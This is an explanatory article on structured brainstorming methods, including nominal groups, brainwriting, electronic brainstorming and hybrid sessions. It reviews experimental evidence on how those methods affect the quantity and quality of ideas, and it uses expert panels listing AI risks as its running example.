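# Structured brainstorming for AI risk: methods, uses and evidence that it improves expert output

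## What structured idea generation is and how its results are scored

Structured idea generation uses a set procedure to draw ideas out of a group of people. Companies use it to find products and slogans, planners use it to learn what residents want, and AI developers and researchers now use it to list the harms that AI systems might cause. Its best-known predecessor is brainstorming, in which people produce as many ideas as they can on a stated question and put off criticism. Psychologists have run experiments on brainstorming since 1958. Most of them counted the ideas produced, and far fewer assessed their quality.

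Suppose twelve specialists have one afternoon to list the ways an advanced AI system could cause serious harm. They could talk as a group, write alone for an hour and then compare notes, or work through a set of questions about who might misuse the system and which safeguard would fail first. Any of these methods would produce a long list, and the lists would probably look equally good. Judging which method worked best requires a standard for comparing the lists, and researchers have never agreed on a single one.

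### Osborn's rules

Brainstorming came out of advertising. Alex Osborn, a partner in the New York agency BBDO, first organised such sessions there in 1939 and published his rules in the 1948 book *Your Creative Power*. Challenger, in *The Man Who Taught Brains to Storm*, a profile from Osborn's old college, reproduces the four of them. In paraphrase:

1. Nobody criticises an idea until the next day.
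2. Wild ideas are welcome, since toning an idea down is easier than thinking one up.
3. Quantity matters, because a bigger pile is likelier to contain winners.
4. People should combine and improve one another's ideas as well as adding their own.

Osborn also wanted five to ten people in the room, senior and junior together, and a problem narrow enough to give them a single target. In his example, ten people spent 90 minutes on the opening of a new drugstore and produced 87 ideas, many of which he called useless and a few brilliant. By his advice, the twelve specialists are slightly too many, and "serious harm from advanced AI" is much too broad a question for one session. His rule on criticism only postpones it until a separate round of judging.

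Osborn's brainstorming rules are based on two testable claims. He thought it almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality, and he also thought that working in a group helps. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) quotes his claim that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

### What the experiments compare

Osborn's four rules deal more with the mood of a meeting than with its procedure, so a group can follow them all without set turns, steps or prompts. Such a session counts as free-form brainstorming. A structured method also specifies who contributes when, in what form, or in answer to which questions.

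*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports workshops that used both free-form and structured brainstorming to list the benefits and risks of a chatbot companion. The free-form teams got a blank canvas. Other teams used the Futures Wheel, which puts a development in the centre (here, the chatbot becoming mainstream) and surrounds it with three rings of consequences, each following from the one before. The remaining teams used Empathy Mapping, in which a team picks one affected person and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. The Futures Wheel breaks Osborn's rule against judging ideas as they are raised, because a consequence goes into the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible.

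Most of the older experiments instead compared an interacting group, whose members hear or see one another's ideas as they go, with a nominal group, in which the same number of people work alone. The experimenter pools the nominal group's lists and removes the duplicates. If four people each write ten ideas and six of the forty repeat earlier ones, the nominal group scores 34. Diehl and Stroebe explain that the pooled score is what one would expect if talking together neither helped nor hurt. Comparing a group of four with one person would only show that four people produce more ideas than one.

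Comparing a team with a nominal group shows the effect of interaction, and comparing it with a free-form group shows the effect of structure. Every team in the workshops of Govers and colleagues worked together, so their results don't show whether the twelve specialists would have done better working alone.

The nominal group technique is a meeting procedure, unlike a nominal group, whose members list ideas privately and have them pooled afterward. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) gives four steps: people write ideas in silence, report them one at a time in a round robin, discuss each to clarify and evaluate it, and vote privately on priorities. According to SSWM, an online toolbox for water and sanitation planners, Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the technique in 1968 for social planning, and it usually involves 9 to 12 people. Specialists sometimes confuse the two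 terms. For example, *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation* (Reinig and Briggs, 2008) uses the technique's name for experiments that only pooled private lists.

### Counting ideas

The most common score is the number of non-duplicate ideas, and counting them takes judgement. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, an assistant copied each idea from a tape onto its own card, and a second assistant did the same for a few of the tapes. Their counts correlated at .94. Reinig and Briggs asked student groups how to fix a struggling business school. They defined an idea as a distinct pair of verb and object, so "Hire more faculty and build more computer labs" counted as two. Their raters agreed on 97% of the ideas.

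AI risks are harder to divide into separate items. An attack on the power grid and an attack on the water supply could count as one risk or two. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague an entry for a chatbot and that "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. This helps, but a team that writes finer-grained notes will still get a higher count for the same amount of thought. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* finds no clear method in engineering design for deciding when two ideas differ enough to count separately. Counts are still popular. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) compares workshop teams by how many second- and third-order risks they found, meaning harms that follow from earlier consequences.

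Reinig and Briggs tested whether good ideas turn up at a steady rate, in which case counting ideas would be enough to score a session. They had 14 groups of five students type solutions to a problem for 40 minutes. Two experts rated every idea from 1 (impossible or useless) to 4 (easy to carry out and solves the whole problem), and the researchers plotted the running total of good ideas against the running total of all ideas. When only ideas rated 4 counted as good, a flattening curve explained 95% of the variation on average, and a straight line explained 87%. With a lenient cutoff of 2, the two fitted about equally well. Later ideas were therefore less likely to be excellent, but not clearly less likely to be passable. Reinig and Briggs suggest that people get stuck in one line of thought, or that a problem runs out of good solutions. They used only one task, so they could not separate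 these explanations, and nobody knows how soon a group listing AI risks would run out of good ideas.

### Rating quality

Researchers can combine raters' scores for individual ideas into a group score in several ways. Adding them up is the worst, because the sum rises with almost every idea and so largely measures how many ideas the group had. Diehl and Stroebe found that nominal groups beat interacting groups in all six studies that used the sum, but they found no consistent pattern on the other quality measures.

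The average has the opposite fault, because a group that adds a real but modest risk to an excellent list lowers its own score. In *On the Measurement of Ideation Quality*, Reinig, Briggs and Nunamaker (2007) compared the count of all ideas, the sum of their quality scores, the average score and the number of good ideas in one experiment, and found that the conclusions depended on the measure. They recommended using only the number of good ideas.

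The number of good ideas depends on the lowest rating that counts as good. Among the 14 student groups, if only a 4 counts, the group with the fewest ideas ranks first, with five good ideas out of 18. With a cutoff of 3, a different group leads with eight out of 48, and with a cutoff of 2, a third group leads with 25 out of 56. Researchers who set the cutoff after seeing the ratings can therefore choose which group ranks first.

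For some purposes, only the best idea matters. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that a firm looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones. They treat ideas as random draws from a distribution of quality, so the expected quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how widely their quality varies. The group must also be able to recognise its best idea.

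The quality of a group's best idea also depends on how much its ideas vary in quality. If quality follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten ideas will score about 6.5 on average, and the best of forty about 7.2. With the same average but twice the standard deviation, the best of ten would score about 8.1. A procedure that makes ideas more uniform in quality could therefore raise the average and still make the best idea worse.

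Girotra and colleagues compared two ways of organising four-person groups and found a much wider gap in the quality of the top five ideas than in average quality. At least 20 business students judged the commercial value of each idea, whereas earlier studies had often relied on one or two research assistants.

### Novelty and coverage

Engineers who study design methods commonly use four criteria from *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2002): quantity, quality, novelty and variety. Novelty is how unusual an idea is. Some researchers measure it by how rarely other participants suggest the same idea, and others ask raters to judge it. Govers and colleagues, for example, used a three-point scale from mundane to imaginative. A novel idea may be false or trivial, but raters do not always judge novelty separately from quality. In a study by Girotra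 and colleagues, two graduate students scored product ideas separately for feasibility, novelty, specificity, demand and overall value, and the five scores were so closely correlated that the researchers used overall measures instead.

Variety is how much the ideas on a list differ from one another. Coverage is the share of all relevant risks or questions that the list includes. Coverage is harder to measure because it requires an independent account of what a complete list would contain, and for AI risk any such account is provisional.

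An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Two groups list AI harms, and raters mark each idea from 1 to 10. Without duplicates, group A has eight ideas, with marks of 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5. Group B has five, with marks of 9, 9, 5, 5 and 4. Five of group A's ideas are ingenious attacks on different public utilities, while group B's ideas are more ordinary and cover five areas.

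| Score | Group A | Group B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-duplicate ideas | 8 | 5 | A |
| Sum of marks | 48 | 32 | A |
| Average mark | 6.0 | 6.4 | B |
| Good ideas (7 or more) | 3 | 2 | A |
| Best idea | 7 | 9 | B |
| Average novelty (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 | A |
| Coverage of ten known kinds of harm | 4 | 5 | B |

Some of these results depend on how the ideas are scored and counted. If an idea must score at least 8 to count as good, group A has no good ideas and group B has two. If the scorer counts the attacks on utilities as one idea, group A drops to four ideas and also loses on quantity.

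### Three things experts produce

The best score to use depends on what the experts are asked to produce. The twelve specialists were asked for a list of risks. The most serious mistake in such a list is usually an omission, so coverage matters most, followed by the number of distinct risks that pass some test of plausibility. The average score hardly matters, because a weak entry wastes a minute of the reader's time, while a missing one may do far more harm. Novelty has some value as a sign that the group has gone beyond the risks everyone already names.

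A research agenda is a shorter list of questions or projects that somebody intends to fund and staff. The argument of Girotra and colleagues applies fairly well here, since a few excellent projects can justify many discarded proposals. The natural scores are the quality of the best idea and the number of good ideas, provided that the scoring covers the projects the group chose. Coverage also matters if the agenda claims to survey a whole field.

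Judgements of probability and priority need different scores. Probabilities are scored for accuracy, commonly with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If specialists give an event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, their penalty is 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. A single penalty is weak evidence of how good the forecasters are, so judging them requires an average over many forecasts. For a ranking by priority, the corresponding measure is selection accuracy, the correlation between a group's scores and the ideas' real value, which can be low even when the ideas are excellent.

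Ideas about AI risk are harder to score than ideas for drugstores, because many concern systems that do not exist yet or events that would happen once if at all. If a rare harm doesn't occur, that is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Developers who believe a warning will also try to prevent the harm, which may remove the evidence that the warning was right. If the harm is slow and spread across society, people may dispute for years whether AI caused it. Research agendas are also hard to judge, because their projects can take years to produce useful results and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found.

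Some risks of products already in use are exceptions. Govers and colleagues gave some teams a tool that drew on the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, so participants could see that romance fraud involving relationship chatbots had happened. Such records can confirm that a risk is real, but a risk missing from them may still be real.

Researchers lack outcomes to check the ideas against, so they ask people to rate them. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, five raters judged each risk on scales that included plausibility, probability, uniqueness, novelty and severity. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Their agreement was good, between 0.69 and 0.85 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. But raters can agree and still be wrong. A team can also score high on probability by listing only obvious risks, and a strange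 but correct warning about AI could score low. Challenger makes a similar complaint about a 1963 brainstorming study that rated ideas on a "Probability Scale", and wonders how the computer mouse would have scored.

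## Why people talking in a group produce fewer ideas

Osborn claimed that people think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Nobody tested this until 1958, when Taylor, Berry and Block ran an experiment at Yale. Twelve groups of four men and another 48 men working alone applied Osborn's rules to the same three problems in the same order. The experimenters then randomly sorted the 48 into twelve nominal groups of four. Diehl and Stroebe report that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, the reverse of what Osborn had claimed.

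The nominal groups also produced more unique ideas and scored higher on three measures that weighted ideas for quality. Osten (1992) notes in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* that the difference in quality disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of ideas. Talking apparently reduced the number of good and bad ideas alike, without making the average idea worse.

Diehl and Stroebe list 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. Bouchard and Hare (1970) tried groups of five, seven and nine, and the gap between nominal and talking groups widened as the groups grew. If that trend continues, twelve specialists talking around a table would fall even further behind the same twelve working alone.

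### Three possible causes

Psychologists had three main explanations for the loss. Free riding means that people make less effort when their ideas are pooled. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of what others will think, which may keep people quiet even when the rules forbid criticism. Production blocking means that ideas are lost because only one person can speak at a time.

Harkins and Petty (1982) had already found some evidence for free riding. They asked people to write uses for an object on cards and drop them into a shared container, so that nobody could tell who had written what. People who believed that each group member had a different object wrote more ideas than people who believed that everyone had the same one. An organiser could apply this by giving each of the twelve specialists a separate area to cover.

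The evidence on fear was harder to interpret. Collaros and Anderson (1969) told the members of some groups that everyone else present had brainstormed in such groups before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members felt more inhibited than people who were told nothing about their colleagues' experience. This should concern anyone who convenes a panel of experts. Diehl and Stroebe point out that the cause may be free riding rather than fear, because people who think they are surrounded by experts may conclude that nobody needs their ideas.

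### Testing each cause

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate the causes. In the first, which tested free riding, 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", either alone or in groups of four. Half expected the experimenters to compare each person's output with another individual's, and the rest expected only the pooled total to count.

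Holding each boy accountable for his own ideas raised output by roughly a third, both in groups and alone, but it didn't close the gap, as it should have if free riding caused the loss. With individual accountability, the talking groups averaged 32 ideas and the nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 84. Without it, the averages were 24 and 65. Whether the boys worked together or alone accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and accountability for less than 8%. Average originality and feasibility hardly differed between the two kinds of group, so the nominal groups also produced more good ideas. When the boys expected individual assessment, the nominal groups had 13 good ideas and the talking groups had 3.

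In the experiment on fear of being judged, 36 psychology students worked alone. Some only spoke into a microphone. Others believed either that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas or that social psychology classes would watch them on video. Believing they had an audience cut the average number of ideas by 36% to 56%, depending on the topic and the audience. On improving life in the suburbs, for example, students with no audience produced 63 ideas each, while students who believed in the judges produced 31. The drop was as large on harmless topics as on politically awkward ones, such as reducing the number of guest workers, although Diehl and Stroebe had expected fear to matter only on the awkward ones.

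Individual accountability had raised the schoolboys' output, but an audience lowered the students'. Diehl and Stroebe think the two groups expected to be judged on different things. The boys thought the experimenters wanted many ideas, so they produced more. The students worried about the quality of their ideas and held some back.

This showed that fear can suppress ideas, but not that it explains why groups do worse. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if people in groups are already afraid of one another, an outside audience should reduce their output less than that of people working alone. They tested this with 64 students. The audience reduced output more among those working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there were only two groups of four for each combination of conditions. Diehl and Stroebe also concede that their reasoning fails if an audience can make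 nervous people more nervous. Even with no outside audience and with individual accountability, however, talking groups averaged only 52.5 ideas, compared with 102 for nominal groups.

The remaining explanation was production blocking. Nobody can remove turn-taking from an ordinary conversation, so Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people in separate rooms. They asked 60 students how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some of the students had a panel of four lights, one for each member of their set of four. Each light came on when its person spoke and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. In two conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off, and in one of these they also heard the others through earphones. In a third, the lights worked the same way, but the experimenters told everyone to ignore them.

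| Condition | Has to wait for a turn | Hears the others | Average ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, and hearing the others made no significant difference. Students who had lights but no earphones knew their colleagues couldn't hear them, so they had no reason to fear being judged by them, and they weren't distracted by talk. They still produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who could speak at will.

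The experiment had only three sets of four students in each condition, so it could detect only large differences, and the gap between 38 and 56 ideas may be real. All the students also expected to be assessed individually, so free riding could add to the loss in an ordinary meeting where nobody keeps track of who said what.

Osten's master's thesis at Purdue University supports the main result with a larger sample of 171 students in groups of three. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, and evaluation by outsiders had no significant effect.

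### Lost speaking time and interrupted thought

The obvious explanation for blocking is a shortage of speaking time. If six people share a 30-minute meeting equally, each speaks for five minutes and listens for 25. Working alone, each has the full 30 minutes, for a total of 180. If it takes 15 seconds to state an idea, the meeting has room for at most 120 ideas, while the six people working alone have room for 720. If twelve specialists shared the same meeting, each would speak for two and a half minutes.

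However, the groups in these experiments did not use all their time. In the unemployment experiment, talk filled only 73% of the 15 minutes. In the experiment with schoolboys, the groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas within 10 to 12 minutes. The unemployment figures imply roughly 12 seconds of talk for each new idea. At that rate, a full 15 minutes of talk would have produced about 76 ideas, well short of 106. The limit on speaking time may therefore explain part of the loss, but not why the students left four minutes unused.

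Diehl and Stroebe first suggested that motivation explained the rest. A person alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the time, whereas a member of a group can sit back and let others talk. Later work put more weight on memory. In *How the group affects the mind*, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) describe idea generation as a repeated search of memory in two stages, in which a person first recalls relevant knowledge and then uses it to produce ideas. They call a search that produces nothing a cognitive failure. In their account, waiting for a turn interferes with both stages.

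One of the twelve specialists might be thinking about hospital software when it occurs to her that an AI system could alter the records of patients' doses. Before she can say so, a colleague begins a two-minute point about elections. She has to hold on to her idea while she waits, which makes it harder to follow it to the next one. By the time she has spoken, she may have lost track of the details about hospitals that would have led her to three more risks. She then has to begin her search again, even though she lost very little speaking time.

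*Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx) reports three experiments that tested the effect of such delays. Participants worked individually at computer terminals while the experimenters simulated the waiting. This design is useful because people working individually can't leave the work to others in a group. A later review of the research, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), concludes that blocking interferes with thinking.

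There is also evidence for Osborn's view that exchanging ideas can stimulate new ones. In the memory model, a colleague's remark can call up knowledge that a person would not have reached alone. The remark about elections might remind the hospital specialist of a risk she had forgotten. But in spoken meetings, waiting to speak has usually reduced the number of ideas more than hearing other people's ideas has increased it. Writing or typing ideas might preserve the benefit without the waiting. Street (1974) found that three-person groups produced more when each member wrote down ideas instead of dictating them to a recorder.

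People in groups often fail to notice that they are producing fewer ideas. One explanation, which The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, attributes to Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, is that group work may give people "a sense of continuous activity" even while they contribute nothing themselves. Someone working alone notices each minute that passes without an idea, but in a meeting somebody else is usually talking during that time. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a brainstorming session worked.

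### The 1991 dispute over causes

A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas statistically combined the results of 20 studies, according to *Creative reflections on brainstorming* (Byron, 2012). Interacting groups did worse than nominal groups on both the quantity and quality of ideas. The loss was larger when groups were bigger, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them. It was also larger when members of the nominal group worked alone than when they worked separately in the same room. Mullen and his colleagues called the long popularity of brainstorming "unequivocally and substantively misguided".

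They disagreed with Diehl and Stroebe about the cause. They thought the pattern pointed to social pressures, such as the arousal people feel in company and their habit of comparing themselves with others, and that it fitted production blocking only marginally and free riding very poorly. The larger loss when an experimenter sat in the room shows why. A silent experimenter takes up nobody's turn, so the larger loss suggests that people were reacting to an audience. Group size is less informative, because a bigger group means both a larger audience and a longer wait for a turn.

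Stroebe and Diehl replied that the meta-analysis could not identify the cause of the gap. In every study it combined, people in interacting groups had to take turns and people in nominal groups did not. Mullen and his colleagues had tested whether each of four other features, which Stroebe and Diehl considered rather arbitrary, made the gap larger or smaller. Similarly, suppose that researchers compare heavy smokers with people who have never smoked, and find the biggest difference in lung disease among those with dusty jobs. The finding shows that dust matters, but not that it matters more than tobacco, because every comparison also included the effect of smoking.

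Stroebe and Diehl also doubted that a meta-analysis could add much when there were few studies and their results already agreed so well. Bond and Van Leeuwen (1991) commented on the dispute and offered an alternative meta-analysis in *Can a Part be Greater Than the Whole?* But no reanalysis of the same comparisons can settle the question, because blocking occurred in all of the interacting groups and none of the nominal ones.

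Stroebe and Diehl have the better case that blocking, or having to wait to speak, is the main cause. The experiment with the lights changed blocking directly and kept other conditions similar, and Osten's larger study found the same effect. The meta-analysis is still a good reason not to treat blocking as the only cause, and so is Diehl and Stroebe's own finding that students produced far fewer ideas when they believed that judges were listening. The dispute matters less to someone planning a meeting than it did to the psychologists, because people who write privately before they talk avoid both the waiting and much of the effect of having an audience.

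### The case for meeting anyway

Supporters of brainstorming can fairly object that laboratory experiments reproduce the method poorly. Osborn complained that people misused his method, and Byron says that most sessions still run without an experienced facilitator. The experimental groups were often students brought together only for the study, with no stake in the problem. Some of the tasks were silly, such as when Maginn and Harris (1980) asked what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand.

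The objection about students is the weaker one, because an early experiment tested professionals. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) reports an experiment with 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, in which nominal groups again produced more ideas. Expertise may also add a problem that student experiments miss. Byron describes research on intelligence analysts in which people failed to mention relevant knowledge that most of their group lacked. The only specialist who knows about a weakness in a safeguard could likewise fail to mention it.

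Better organisation probably helps. Bouchard (1972) had the members of some groups speak in a fixed order and say "pass" when they had nothing to add, and these groups produced more ideas. Byron also cites studies from 1959 in which groups given Osborn's guidelines had more and better ideas than groups given none. A good facilitator can keep a group going after the obvious ideas run out, which in Byron's experience is when the unusual ones appear.

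But comparing a well-run group with a badly run one doesn't show that either would beat the same people working alone. Even with a facilitator, only one person can speak at a time, and everyone may wait longer while somebody writes each idea on a flip chart. The results with untrained students may exaggerate how many ideas a skilled team loses by talking in a group, but they give no reason to expect it to gain any.

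Another defence is that meetings do more than produce ideas. In *Brainstorming groups in context* (1996), Sutton and Hargadon studied IDEO, a product design firm that brainstorms constantly. They reported six benefits that laboratory researchers had overlooked or had not treated as measures of success. The sessions helped the firm remember earlier design solutions, gave designers varied work, encouraged them to act on what they knew while continuing to doubt it, and let them earn status by showing technical skill. The sessions also impressed clients and brought in income. Sutton and Hargadon concluded that the number of ideas may not deserve more weight than other measures of a session's success.

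The first three benefits could matter to people who study AI risk. They might learn that a colleague has already tried a safeguard, or that they understand a risk less well than they thought. It's less clear that competition for status would help, because people could gain more status from an impressive technical argument than from a dull but serious warning. Impressing clients and earning fees may be good for a design firm, but they don't make a list of risks more complete.

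Sutton and Hargadon's study was qualitative and did not test whether IDEO's designers would have produced more ideas alone. It gives a good reason to hold meetings, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on how many ideas people produce in them. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people first develop ideas individually and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. That order would probably preserve most of what IDEO's designers gained from one another, because they could still explain their ideas, recall old solutions and question what they thought they knew.

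## Writing alone before sharing

When Diehl and Stroebe advised people in 1987 to think alone and then meet, several meeting procedures already gave people private time before anyone spoke, or had everyone write at once so that nobody had to wait. These procedures all reduce blocking, but they have their own drawbacks, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### The nominal group technique

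The nominal group technique begins with about 10 minutes of silent writing. Members then share their ideas in a round robin, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, while a facilitator copies each idea onto a flip chart in the speaker's own words. Members don't debate the ideas yet, but they can write down new ones prompted by what they hear. They then discuss the list for 30 to 45 minutes and may merge or add items but not remove any. Finally, they rank the items privately and the facilitator adds up the rankings. Van de Ven and Delbecq compared the technique with ordinary interacting groups in 1974 and found that it led to more unique ideas, more even participation and greater satisfaction.

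The technique removes blocking only while people are writing. They take turns again in the round robin, although they can check their notes if they forget what they meant to say. The bigger problem is how long sharing takes. If each of the twelve specialists writes down ten risks, reading all 120 aloud at 15 seconds each takes half an hour, and discussing each for one minute takes another two hours. The facilitator could ask for only five risks per person, but people would probably drop the ones they felt least sure about, which may include the least obvious ones.

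Reading a list aloud also shows who wrote it. A specialist who works for an AI developer might write down a risk that embarrasses her employer and then skip it when her turn comes.

### Passing ideas on paper

In brainwriting, participants pass their ideas around on paper instead of reading them aloud. Bernd Rohrbach published its best-known form, 6-3-5, in a German sales magazine in 1968. Six people each take a sheet with the question at the top and a grid of six rows and three columns. They have five minutes to write three ideas in the first row. Everyone then passes their sheet to the right, reads the one they receive and fills in its next row, either developing the earlier ideas or adding new ones. After six rounds, or 30 minutes, the sheets are full.

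Six sheets, each with six rows of three ideas, hold 108 ideas. In general, *n* people can write 3*n*² ideas in 5*n* minutes, which gives 48 for four people and 147 for seven. The figure of 108 is a maximum, though descriptions of the method often present it as the yield. A group reaches it only if everyone fills every space and nobody repeats an idea, and people can repeat each other unknowingly because they can't see what is being written on the other five sheets. If a quarter of the entries are repeats, 81 ideas remain.

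The quota can also hold people back. The 6-3-5 method produces at most 0.6 ideas per person per minute. In Diehl and Stroebe's unemployment experiment, students working alone produced about 1.8 per minute. They were speaking, which is faster than writing, and they would probably have slowed down in a longer session. Still, three ideas in five minutes is a low limit for short answers, but it may be too many for risks that each take a paragraph to explain.

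The method also scales badly. Twelve specialists in one circle could write 432 ideas in an hour, but in the last round each would have five minutes to read 33 ideas and add three more. Two circles of six would avoid this, but neither circle would see the other's ideas. *Group Ideation with Brainwriting*, a design research paper, recommends 6-3-5 for restraining dominant participants and encouraging withdrawn ones. It also observes that creativity drops sharply around the time the sheets have gone full circle, so extra rounds may add little.

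Other forms of brainwriting have no quota. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy, 2018) describes groups whose members write each idea on a slip of paper, then either put the slips in the middle of the table for anyone to read or pass them from person to person. Passing makes people read one another's ideas, but it can interrupt their own thinking. In a short session at one of the researchers' workshops, people produced twice as many ideas in writing as by talking.

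Paulus and colleagues also report that writing groups can beat nominal groups, which talking groups did not do in any of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe listed. The NeuroLeadership Institute, a consultancy, describes one experiment in which group members wrote down uses for a paperclip and passed the sheet on for others to add to. They produced more ideas than the same number of people writing separately. As of 2018, Paulus and colleagues knew of no study that compared ways of sharing slips or tested how large a writing group can usefully be.

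### Typing at the same time

In electronic brainstorming, everyone types at once and the software shows each new idea to the whole group, often anonymously. *Brainstorming Electronically*, an early article in MIT Sloan Management Review based on experience of more than a hundred sessions, called this a better way to generate ideas than either group discussion or working alone.

Dornburg, Stevens and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research in *Improving Human Effectiveness for Extreme-Scale Problem Solving*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and concluded that groups that brainstorm electronically almost always do better than groups that speak. A 1994 experiment they describe, by Valacich, Dennis and Connolly, helps to explain why. The experimenters altered the software for half the participants so that only one person could type at a time, and these groups did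 worse than the others. In another experiment, by Cooper and colleagues (1998), anonymous groups produced more highly controversial ideas than groups whose members identified their contributions. Anonymity could therefore help a specialist who worries about embarrassing her employer.

It is much less clear whether electronic groups also beat nominal groups. Dornburg and colleagues cite studies that favour each side and several that found no difference, including a 2007 meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula. In *Electronic Brainstorming*, Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999) compared nominal groups, talking groups, and anonymous and non-anonymous electronic groups. Some of the groups had worked together before and others were new, and the topics varied in how socially sensitive they were. Nominal groups produced significantly more than any of the others overall, and did at least as well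 as electronic groups even in conditions chosen to favour the latter.

Pinsonneault and colleagues called the advantage of electronic brainstorming an "illusion of productivity". Participants' mistaken sense of doing well can also mislead researchers who measure success by self-report. The gains from reading other people's ideas may be smaller than supporters expect, and the medium has drawbacks that working alone does not. *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis and Williams, 2008) describes one of these, cognitive interference, in which other people's ideas disrupt a person's own train of thought.

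In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich largely accepted that any benefit for small groups was an illusion, but wrote that large electronic groups clearly beat nominal ones. Pinsonneault and colleagues answered that neither theory nor evidence had established that advantage for groups of nine or more.

Group size might matter because twelve people working alone will repeat one another more than four will, and the experimenter strikes out the repeats. People who can see a shared screen can avoid duplicates, and in a larger group they also see more ideas that might prompt new ones. Dornburg and colleagues note that most studies used groups of three or four, and that electronic groups did better in the studies with 12 to 18 people. But Dennis and Valacich themselves worked on three of the four studies cited for this, so the finding needs more independent support.

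The Sandia researchers then ran their own experiment, with a larger group than usual and a real problem. The laboratory's president wanted ideas about how employees see their place in the organisation, how to balance management with employees' autonomy, and how to develop leaders. Over four days, 69 employees and contractors typed ideas into a website. Thirty of them could see one another's ideas, and 39 could see only their own. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of ideas per person. Two raters scored the ideas from 1 to 7, and the best ideas of people who worked alone scored higher on originality (4.71 against 3.66), feasibility and effectiveness.

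This is evidence against a large benefit from sharing, but it isn't decisive. The study counted ideas per person, so when several people working alone had the same idea, it was counted more than once. Pooling their lists would have removed the repeats. The researchers had also mistakenly told everyone that they would see other people's ideas, and those who couldn't were annoyed until a correction went out after the first day. Another 51 people enrolled but contributed nothing. The specialists would lose little by typing alone first and opening the shared list later.

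### A test of working alone and then together

Girotra and colleagues tested that order directly, although their groups talked in the second stage instead of typing. The participants were 44 students on an advanced product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, all trained in generating ideas. They worked in random groups of four to invent either sports products or products for student rooms. Each student took part in both a team session and a hybrid session, in which they worked alone before talking as a group. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and the tasks so that neither practice nor an easier task would explain the results.

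In the team sessions, four students worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid sessions, students worked alone for 10 minutes and ranked their own ideas, then spent 20 minutes in groups of four sharing those ideas and developing more. After either kind of session, the group had another five minutes to agree on its five best ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and a panel of 88 college students used the same scale to rate how likely they would be to buy each product.

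| Measure | Hybrid | Team | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Average idea, commercial value | 4.79 | 4.52 | Yes |
| Average idea, likelihood of buying | 4.93 | 4.58 | Yes |
| Best five ideas, commercial value | 6.03 | 5.18 | Yes |
| Best five ideas, likelihood of buying | 6.20 | 5.30 | Yes |
| Five ideas the group chose, commercial value | 4.63 | 4.77 | No |
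| Five ideas the group chose, likelihood of buying | 4.95 | 4.63 | Yes |

Hybrid groups produced 2.4 times as many ideas, although the paper's text says "about three times". Girotra and colleagues estimate that the seemingly small difference in average quality on a ten-point scale could move an idea about 30 places in a ranking of 100.

Hybrid groups lost most of their advantage in quality when they chose their favourite ideas. The five ideas they picked had no more commercial value than their average idea. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the panels' ratings was only 0.16 to 0.18 for hybrid groups and 0.08 to 0.10 for teams. Girotra and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups judge ideas better than teams do, but the published figures show only that the hybrid correlation is reliably above zero and the team correlation isn't. That doesn't establish that the two differ. The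 rankings students made alone, before meeting, matched the panels' ratings better than either kind of group ranking did.

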